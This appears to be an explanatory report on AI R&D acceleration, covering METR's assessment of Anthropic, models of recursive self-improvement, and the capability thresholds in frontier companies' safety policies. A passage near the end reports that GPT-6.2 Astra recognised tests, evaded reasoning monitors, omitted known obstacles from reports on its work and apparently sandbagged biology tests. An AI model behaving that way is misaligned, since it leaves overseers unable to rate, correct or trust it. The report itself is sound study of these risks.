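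METR has also criticised how Anthropic used its surveys. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said that the survey results cited there provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also considered the answers behind the 12x figure very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls on the company's Slack and people had put little effort into them.

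### One scale for many benchmarks

To measure whether models are improving faster, researchers need a scale that covers several years. A single benchmark rarely lasts that long before it reaches saturation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, solves this by combining many benchmarks. It gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

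A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. This lets it compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models were scored on both models' benchmarks.

On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Acceleration is the present rate of progress divided by an earlier one, so the scale's arbitrary units don't affect it. Doubling every score would double both rates and leave their ratio unchanged. A bigger problem is that ten points at the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of progress as ten points at the bottom. If they represent less, progress could be slowing even while the index rises steadily.

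Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which also covers models it hasn't released. The tasks behind it are well specified, so a computer or a language model can grade the answers. Both versions therefore leave out much of the messy work that people do inside AI companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

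Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. METR conducted about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, records of which employees had contributed to progress, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration met with METR often and did some of the analysis. This must have helped METR understand the data, but it also gave Anthropic some influence over how METR interpreted them.

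METR's main estimate compares how fast Anthropic's AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the central results at length, and Bot Mutiny and Infobae report the alternatives.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2x |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8x) |
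| AECI under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9x |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7x |

If Anthropic's models had been gaining ten points a year before October 2025, a 1.9x acceleration would mean they now gain 19 a year. METR describes this as roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8x understates the uncertainty in the result because it doesn't account for METR's choice of method. Other choices produced estimates as low as 1.1x, which would be almost no acceleration.

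METR's overall judgement was that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. It attached no probability to this statement and didn't treat either number as a limit, although Infobae says that the true figure could lie between the two and thezvi calls them a confidence interval. The statement is also about how fast capabilities are improving, while the 95% interval is about how fast scores on one index are rising.

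The 1.4x estimate is the hardest to reconcile with the headline result. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the others' scores are a worse guide to real ability. The first explanation would weaken METR's conclusion, while the second would leave it mostly unchanged.

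METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but says this is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. If both figures are right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without the extra help from AI.

Staff told METR that most of the help came from AI assisting people, not from fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's view in similar terms, saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So a company can apparently double its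 pace while people still lead the research.

A doubled pace could still be a one-off gain. To show compounding, METR would need to find that the acceleration was growing as each model improved on the last. It has some reason to suspect this, since it thinks AI's contribution has grown over time, but a single year with a few new models is a short time to detect it.

### The evidence that METR could not publish

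Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the redacted parts include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full report.

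Readers can see only the AECI estimate, which is part of the evidence METR relied on. METR may have a much stronger case than it was able to publish. But it also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it seems to have changed its mind. This is some reassurance, because people are less likely to have gone looking for a conclusion they didn't expect. Still, the team had spent 11 weeks surrounded by people who believed in rapid progress, and it worked mainly with data those people had prepared.

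Anthropic had mixed incentives. It was about to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain from appearing to make fast progress. But its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, and fast progress brings additional obligations under the company's safety policy. Its public statements before the assessment were more cautious than METR's conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's public risk report of August, in which the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

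The private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was slightly below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the total could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

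The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was technically accurate but misleading. The episode shows how much companies can influence public understanding even when they report a number honestly. Without METR's access, nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the two versions.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. On the day METR published, he promised that Anthropic would share its own analysis in the coming weeks. That analysis would be most useful if it included AECI scores and dates for every model, because outsiders could then repeat METR's central calculation.

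### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

Public models show a steadier trend. Epoch AI, using data up to 1 September 2026, found that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, but the public trend shows no sign of another doubling after October 2025. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, 17 points in about 13 months, is only slightly above the trend.

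METR's defenders reply that the public trend leaves out the models that matter most. According to The Indian Express, METR's data include three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7x in the technical report on Haiku 5.5 because it includes data from newer models. Anthropic's September technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a lower figure of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi.

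Longer delays before release could also hide an acceleration. Suppose a company releases models two months after training them, and a year later the delay has grown to five months. During that year, the public would see only nine months' worth of the company's progress. If the company was working at 1.9 times its old pace throughout, the public would see progress at about 1.4 times the old pace. Companies do seem to be keeping their best models internal for longer, so this explanation is plausible. But it also means that much of the evidence for a new acceleration comes from a few models that outsiders can't test.

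Ramez Naam, who has criticised METR's time-horizon chart, asked in September 2026 where the "intelligence explosion" was, arguing in part that agents' success rate on OpenAI's real research tasks looked flat. Later OpenAI data weaken this argument, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. But his broader concern still applies to AECI. If models improve mainly at work that a machine can grade, an index of such work will overstate how much more useful they have become to researchers.

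METR acknowledges this possibility and also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's related concern that the company may have understated its earlier progress. But the estimate could also be too low, because growth may have sped up further in the latest months and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects.

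Revenue reflects messy work as well as work that is easy to grade, because customers pay for both, but its recent acceleration doesn't settle whether progress has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. It also points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's own growth sped up.

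Two imaginary companies illustrate the effect. One starts with $9 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while the other starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. These numbers are close to the real ones.

These doubts make 1.9x a rough estimate, but few of them suggest that progress has not sped up. The lower estimates, including 1.4x with all developers' models and 1.5x in Anthropic's September report, still show some acceleration. The case for a full doubling is weaker because it depends on unreleased models and redacted evidence.

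### How 12x productivity could produce 1.9x progress

If Anthropic's researchers really are 12 times as productive, it may seem strange that their models improve only 1.9 times as fast. One explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work. As an illustration, suppose a project has a part that AI makes 12 times faster and a part that takes as long as before. If the first part is a fraction p of the original time:

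overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ 12)

For an overall speed-up of 1.9x, p must be about 52%. In a project that used to take 100 days, AI would cut 52 days of work to a little over four and leave the other 48 days unchanged, for a total of about 53 days. Nobody has measured p at Anthropic, so this calculation shows only that the two figures can be consistent.

On this account, improving the AI assistant would soon make little difference. Even if it did its part instantly, the project would still take 48 days, so progress could never exceed about 2.1 times the old rate. To go faster, Anthropic would have to use AI to shorten the other parts of the project, such as waiting for experiments or deciding what to try.

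Cotra reconciles the figures in another way. She treats a model's capabilities as the product of two things: the computing power used to train it, and improvements in software that make the same computing power go further. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. When s is the share of ordinary progress that comes from software:

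overall acceleration = (1 − s) + s × acceleration of software

To double the overall rate of progress, software must improve three times as fast as usual if it normally accounts for half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two-thirds. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI isn't responsible for all of the acceleration.

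Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a deliberately simple model, Cotra assumes that experiments and researchers' labour matter equally for finding software improvements. Software progress then speeds up by the square root of the uplift in labour, so doubling or tripling its speed requires an uplift of 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work. Cotra estimates that after several months at the faster pace, researchers may need an uplift of about 10x to maintain it, which she finds surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported.

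The match is less impressive than it looks, because the required uplift depends heavily on how much labour matters. If labour counts for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, the required uplift before the easy ideas run out is about three to five times. If the shares are reversed, it is eight to 27 times. Nearly any answer from Anthropic's staff would have fitted one of these versions. Cotra's model does show that 12x productivity and 1.9x progress are compatible, and that researchers' uplift probably has to be much larger than the acceleration it produces.

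Neither account depends on the 12x figure being accurate. With equal shares throughout, a 4x uplift would make software improve twice as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast, well within the range that wouldn't surprise METR. Given how badly developers judged their own speed in 2025, it is quite possible that Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift and that METR's headline figure is also somewhat too high.

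The two accounts imply very different gains from raising the uplift from 12x to 24x. If AI can't help with 48% of the work, the pace would barely change. In Cotra's model with equal shares, and leaving aside the exhaustion of easy ideas, overall acceleration would rise from about 2.2x to 2.9x. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

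## Theory: when the loop would sustain itself

Whether AI improvement is recursive depends on how large a further gain each gain causes. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as before, but neither that pace nor any particular level of ability shows that the improvement is recursive. A very capable model might speed up research once without making its successor any better at speeding it up again, while a weaker one might start a series of growing gains.

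Suppose a new model adds 10 points to research productivity, and each later gain is 0.6 times the one before. The gains are 10, 6, 3.6, 2.16 and so on, and their total never exceeds 25. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the one before, the first five total about 74, and the gains keep growing.

The 25 points are only the extra progress that the first gain sets off. Research continues beyond that because people keep working and companies keep buying chips.

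In his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good assumed that this ratio would be high enough. Two papers from September 2026 break the ratio into parts that are measurable in principle.

### Three links in a loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow a gain once around a loop. Research effort, R, comes from people, AI systems and experiments. It raises algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computation to train a model of the same ability. Higher efficiency raises the models' capability, C, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has a strength:

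- r is the percentage by which A eventually rises if R rises by 1% and stays there.
- c is the percentage by which C rises if A rises by 1%.
- u is the percentage by which R rises if C rises by 1%.

The first link needs the most explanation, because it includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In a standard economic model of research, efficiency grows at this rate:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ ÷ A^β

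λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly discovery gets harder as efficiency rises. If effort R rises by 1%, efficiency A at first grows about λ% faster. But each 1% that A rises above its old path slows its growth by about β%. The two effects cancel once A is λ ÷ β percent above that path, so r = λ ÷ β.

An extra 1% of research effort therefore comes back as a further r × c × u percent. The loop sustains an acceleration by itself if:

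r × c × u > 1

If r is 1, c is 2 and u is 0.3, the product is 0.6, as in the first example. With staff and computing power fixed, progress would continue but slow down. If the product were exactly 1, efficiency would grow at a steady percentage rate, and above 1 that rate would rise.

### Delays, losses and several companies

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calls his version of the ratio a reproduction number, a term best known from epidemics, where it means how many people each patient infects:

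reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

The gain, a, is how strongly better AI would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. Some of it is lost in review, testing and training, and χ is the fraction of the benefit, between 0 and 1, that reaches the next model. The hardness, σ, is how quickly further improvement gets more difficult.

If we ignore delays and measure progress by the logarithm of efficiency, the two conditions are the same. Burtsev's σ then corresponds to β, and χ × a corresponds to λ × c × u.

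The models apply the condition in different settings. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would speed up if staff and computing power stopped growing. Burtsev asks whether a small extra gain grows or fades while ordinary progress continues. In his basic model, more researchers or chips make progress faster without changing the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a second loop, in which better AI models earn more money, which buys more chips and data. That loop could help sustain an acceleration even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone.

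Burtsev's model includes a delay before a gain leads to better research, which he sets at six months for illustration. With a ratio of 1.2, a lead could then grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year, however many researchers the company employed. So recursive improvement could begin without anyone noticing, and much faster progress might come entirely from buying chips.

The ratio can also rise above 1 and fall back. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, it starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 as more of AI's work reaches the next model, and then falls because improvements get harder. It is above 1 only briefly, well before AI reaches what he labels artificial general intelligence, meaning broad competence across tasks. Even in a scenario where the ratio never reaches 1, AI reaches his higher threshold, superintelligence, about 22 years sooner than in one without feedback. He chose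 the inputs to show how the model behaves, so these aren't forecasts.

Companies also learn from one another. If a 10-point gain at either of two companies leads to 7 more points there and 4 at its rival, each company's own ratio is only 0.7, but the ratio for the two together is 1.1. Assessing one company alone could therefore miss recursive improvement across the industry.

### What moves the ratio

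Better AI researchers may need more experiments than a company has chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If experiments become the bottleneck, a more capable model adds less research effort and u falls.

Tasks that AI can't do may limit progress to what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. As AI makes some parts of training cheaper, the parts it can't improve account for a growing share of the cost. Other parts can be improved only a little. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

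In the other direction, u rises as AI takes over more of the work. Cheaper models let a company run more copies, and a new approach to AI can create more easy improvements to find. But more copies may not help much yet. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the gains from spending more on agents roughly levelled off in the low thousands of dollars per run.

The research loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so it could speed up without AI improving any faster at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, particularly in work that a computer can check.

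### A rough estimate for today's AI

Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index (ECI), so c and u have unusual units.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and so have staff and experimental computing power, roughly |
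| c | 6.5 | ECI points gained when training computation grows about 2.7-fold |
| u needed | 0.15 | One divided by 6.5 |
| u estimated | 0.09 | A reported 4x uplift, spread over a 16-point rise in ECI |

So each ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive, but the estimate is about 9%. The ratio is therefore just under 0.6, close to that in the first example.

The 9% comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the older model gave no uplift. For the later figure, they use the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview, which they think is very likely too high. If the true uplift was just above the 2x minimum that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output, the ratio would be about 0.3. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent points were probably worth more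 than early ones.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it in the same calculation raises r to 2.1 and the ratio to about 1.2. Self-sustaining acceleration could then have already begun, so their conclusion is much less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

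### Whether METR's findings change the estimate

METR's November report is mostly evidence about u. Staff's reported uplift has doubled since Mythos 5, to about 12x. With the other inputs unchanged, that doubling would pass the threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 ECI points better, which is roughly four months of progress at the public pace, or two months at twice that pace. A larger gap seems more likely, which would leave u below the threshold, and the 12x figure is itself weak evidence.

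The measured doubling of Anthropic's pace can't replace u in the formula, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing while its models improved, and the condition concerns what would happen without such growth. METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration suggests that u has risen, but it doesn't show how much research effort each point of capability adds.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. We could tell from the ratio whether it compounds, but METR's public findings don't settle the question.

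### The case for an explosion after full automation

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) look further ahead, to a time when AI does all AI research. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

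Under full automation, the condition simplifies to r > 1. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency, which produces better researchers rather than more of them, is worth just as much. Research effort then grows in proportion to software quality, so c × u equals 1.

AI could supply a very large research workforce. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would amount to 20 million researcher-days of work. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way in this estimate, and assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

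For r they use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. (Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 isn't directly comparable, because it covers computing power as well as labour.) Averaging across the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

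That forecast is very sensitive to r. If we swap the two numbers, so that λ is 1.01 and β is 1.40, r falls to 0.72 and each doubling takes 31% longer than the last. The nine doublings would then take over 12 years instead of 17 months. An r of 0.72 is near the bottom of the 90% range for one of the three areas, and the range for another extends down to 0.38.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and describe the evidence as preliminary. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

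### The objection from diminishing returns

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that science is already a self-improving system, since its discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet progress has not exploded, even though the number of scientists and research spending have grown enormously. On this view, each advance makes the next one harder, and the same will be true of AI research.

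The history of research supports part of this argument. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI differs from these fields because a better AI model can itself do AI research, adding to the workforce. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they outweigh the growth of that workforce, which would mean r is below 1. The published estimates tend to put r above 1 but don't rule out a value below it.

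A more specific version of the objection is that some of the gains attributed to software in estimates of r may have depended on computing power, because the estimates come from years in which companies rapidly bought more chips. Research by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms for pre-training improved by about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If new methods work only on ever larger training runs, millions of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon have little left to improve.

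Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible reply. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because companies were planning them. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at a frontier company.

Extra researchers also get in one another's way or duplicate work, and some problems have to be solved in sequence. The economic models have been tested only against growth of a few percent a year, so they may be badly wrong about a workforce that doubles every few months.

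Both sides agree that an explosion would eventually end. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 at some point because computation has physical limits, but they disagree with the sceptics about how much progress would come first. Diminishing returns are a strong argument against endless acceleration but a much weaker one against a few years of it.

### What someone would have to measure

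The least certain link is u, the research effort that a more capable model adds. Most uplift studies compare work with AI to work without it. To estimate u, a company would need to randomly assign its researchers to a newer or an older model and compare how much each group improves the company's systems. The Decoder reports that METR says even the simpler comparison, with and without AI, would be extremely informative but is hard to organise.

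Spending gives a less direct estimate of u. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, u equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the value of a better model compared with more copies of the old one. Older data put that value between 0.15 and 0.3 per ECI point. At 0.3, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold of 0.15. At 0.15, it would have to spend the entire budget.

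Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on that share. OpenAI has said only that the fraction of its research computing power going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different implications for u.

Estimating r requires knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency and each research input have grown. Outsiders have few reliable figures for the computation used to train models since 2024, and headcounts rarely separate researchers from other staff. Cunningham and colleagues suggest gauging how much a chip shortage would slow research by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective but easy to collect.

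Burtsev's model would also require companies to track how many of AI's improvements reach the next model, how long they take to get there, and how much rivals benefit. This would be difficult for outsiders. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models for its assessment. The spending shares should be much easier to obtain, since companies could calculate them from their own accounts.

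## Milestones as triggers in company policies and red lines

A poor milestone can do more harm in a company policy than in a forecast, where it leads to a bad prediction. If a company has promised to tighten its security or stop training when it reaches the milestone, a wrong measurement could leave a dangerous model unprotected or halt useful work unnecessarily. The promise also gives the company a reason to prefer one result over another.

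To work as a trigger, a milestone needs a definition, someone to measure it, a deadline for acting and a consequence. Suppose a company promises to strengthen its security once AI has doubled the pace of its research. Nobody can hold the company to this without knowing what pace the doubling is measured from, who will measure it, how long the company then has to act, and what stronger security means.

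### What the companies' policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement as one of three "tracked categories" of risky capability, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. Its second version, from April 2025, sets a High and a Critical level for each. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

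| Level | What counts as reaching it | Indicator | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Leading if tests predict the help, lagging if OpenAI waits to observe it | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Leading | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
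| | Or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Lagging | The same |
| Anthropic | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one | Lagging if observed, leading if projected | Much stronger security, and monitoring of AI development inside the company |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Lagging | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
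| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Leading | Tighter security than for acceleration |

OpenAI's lagging condition for Critical amounts to a fivefold acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is twofold, and Google DeepMind's has no number. A doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic would fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

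OpenAI's lagging condition would also trigger very late. The company's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, shortened to four weeks. If OpenAI had to sustain that pace for three months before the condition applied, it would already have produced about three model generations, which would have taken more than a year at the 2024 rate. The leading condition is meant to catch the danger sooner, but applying it requires someone to decide what makes a research agent superhuman.

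Google's position is unclear. therandomarchivist's *2027* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already improving the speed of training and releases. Both descriptions sound like Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but neither man gave a rate, and the policy leaves the meaning of "substantially" to the company's judgement.

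### Anthropic's two years in one

In November 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her statement, which thezvi quotes, is based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic had used such triggers for some time. In March 2025, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* described two conditions for new protections: a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or one that made AI scale up too quickly. The policy at the time measured scaling by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The threshold was a year, observed or projected, in which the effective compute of the world's best model grew as much as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put average growth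 at about 35-fold a year, which made the threshold roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35).

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the current line as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's similar-sounding finding is not a direct match because METR used benchmark scores and compared them with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

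The choice of baseline could change whether Anthropic is over the threshold. Epoch AI found that the pace of frontier progress nearly doubled around April 2024. If Anthropic followed the same trend, twice its pace in 2024 and 2025 would be almost four times its earlier pace, which is far above the threshold. But METR also warned that Anthropic's progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow, which would put the company closer to the threshold or below it.

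It also matters whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part AI causes. If Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, as METR's guess implies, AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), short of a doubling.

METR's confidence interval extends well above and below a doubling, so agreeing on the method would not settle whether a company has reached the line. It has if a doubling only needs to be plausible, but not if the company must be nearly sure of one. Unless the policy specifies how sure the company must be, that choice will be made after the result is known.

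Some critics think the estimate is too high. Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. With that jump accounted for, the scores imply an acceleration of only about 1.4x. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact.

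Anthropic changed its answer within three months. In its August risk report, the company judged that it had not reached the line. ETV Bharat reported that the analysis Sam McCandlish promised in November would include where Anthropic stands against its policy. Then, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the line, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. So the company now appears to agree with Cotra.

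The consequences are less clear. Anthropic planned to have stronger protections ready by the time it reached the threshold, including security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers. Rodriguez reports that the company has so far said only that it is evaluating the implications. A company can't build that kind of security in a few weeks, so a threshold with this deadline is useful only if someone predicts well in advance when it will be crossed.

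### OpenAI's High rating

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published a system card, its report on tests and safeguards, for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that Astra, but not Sol, meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) also reports the rating. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had placed all three GPT-5.6 models below High.

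OpenAI used five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a program that does a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at one task, within a fixed budget |
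| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition and predict hidden examples |

On the NanoGPT test, therandomarchivist reports that Astra cut training time by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%, making training about 1.75 and 1.17 times as fast. These results aren't directly comparable to the 1.5% gain Claude Opus 4.8 made in the volunteers' speedrun, because the volunteers' code was already much harder to improve.

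The tests are good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at research engineering. They are weaker evidence for the High level as OpenAI defines it, because none of them measures how much more researchers achieve with the model's help. An assistant could do well on all five tests and still save little time if people had to check everything it did. thezvi considers the tests too few to give a great picture but good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally, though outsiders can't check that experience.

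OpenAI calls Astra the first High model it has deployed *externally*, so an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier. When the company announced in September that it had achieved an automated research intern, it had not, by its own account, released any model at the High level. An intern that handles some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days is not obviously less useful than a mid-career engineer's help, so the two descriptions could well refer to almost the same ability.

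Despite the High rating, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT subscribers access to Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists its basic prices as 20% lower than those of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during internal training and testing. It worries that a model could alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about experiments. Such contributions might look like ordinary work but compromise the safety measures for later models.

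A Critical rating might not stop a release either. Both GPT-6.2 models have that rating for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released them with restrictions on what they will help users do.

A model can distort its own rating. Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. thezvi suspects that it underperformed on biology tests because it recognised them as tests, a guess based partly on an outside evaluator finding much larger improvements than OpenAI did. If a model did the same on tests of AI research, its developer could unintentionally rate it too low.

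### Who measures, and who can change the rule

Each company measures itself and decides what the result means. Before its long assessment of Anthropic, METR reviewed the claims about automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. METR later found something very similar to such an acceleration at Anthropic.

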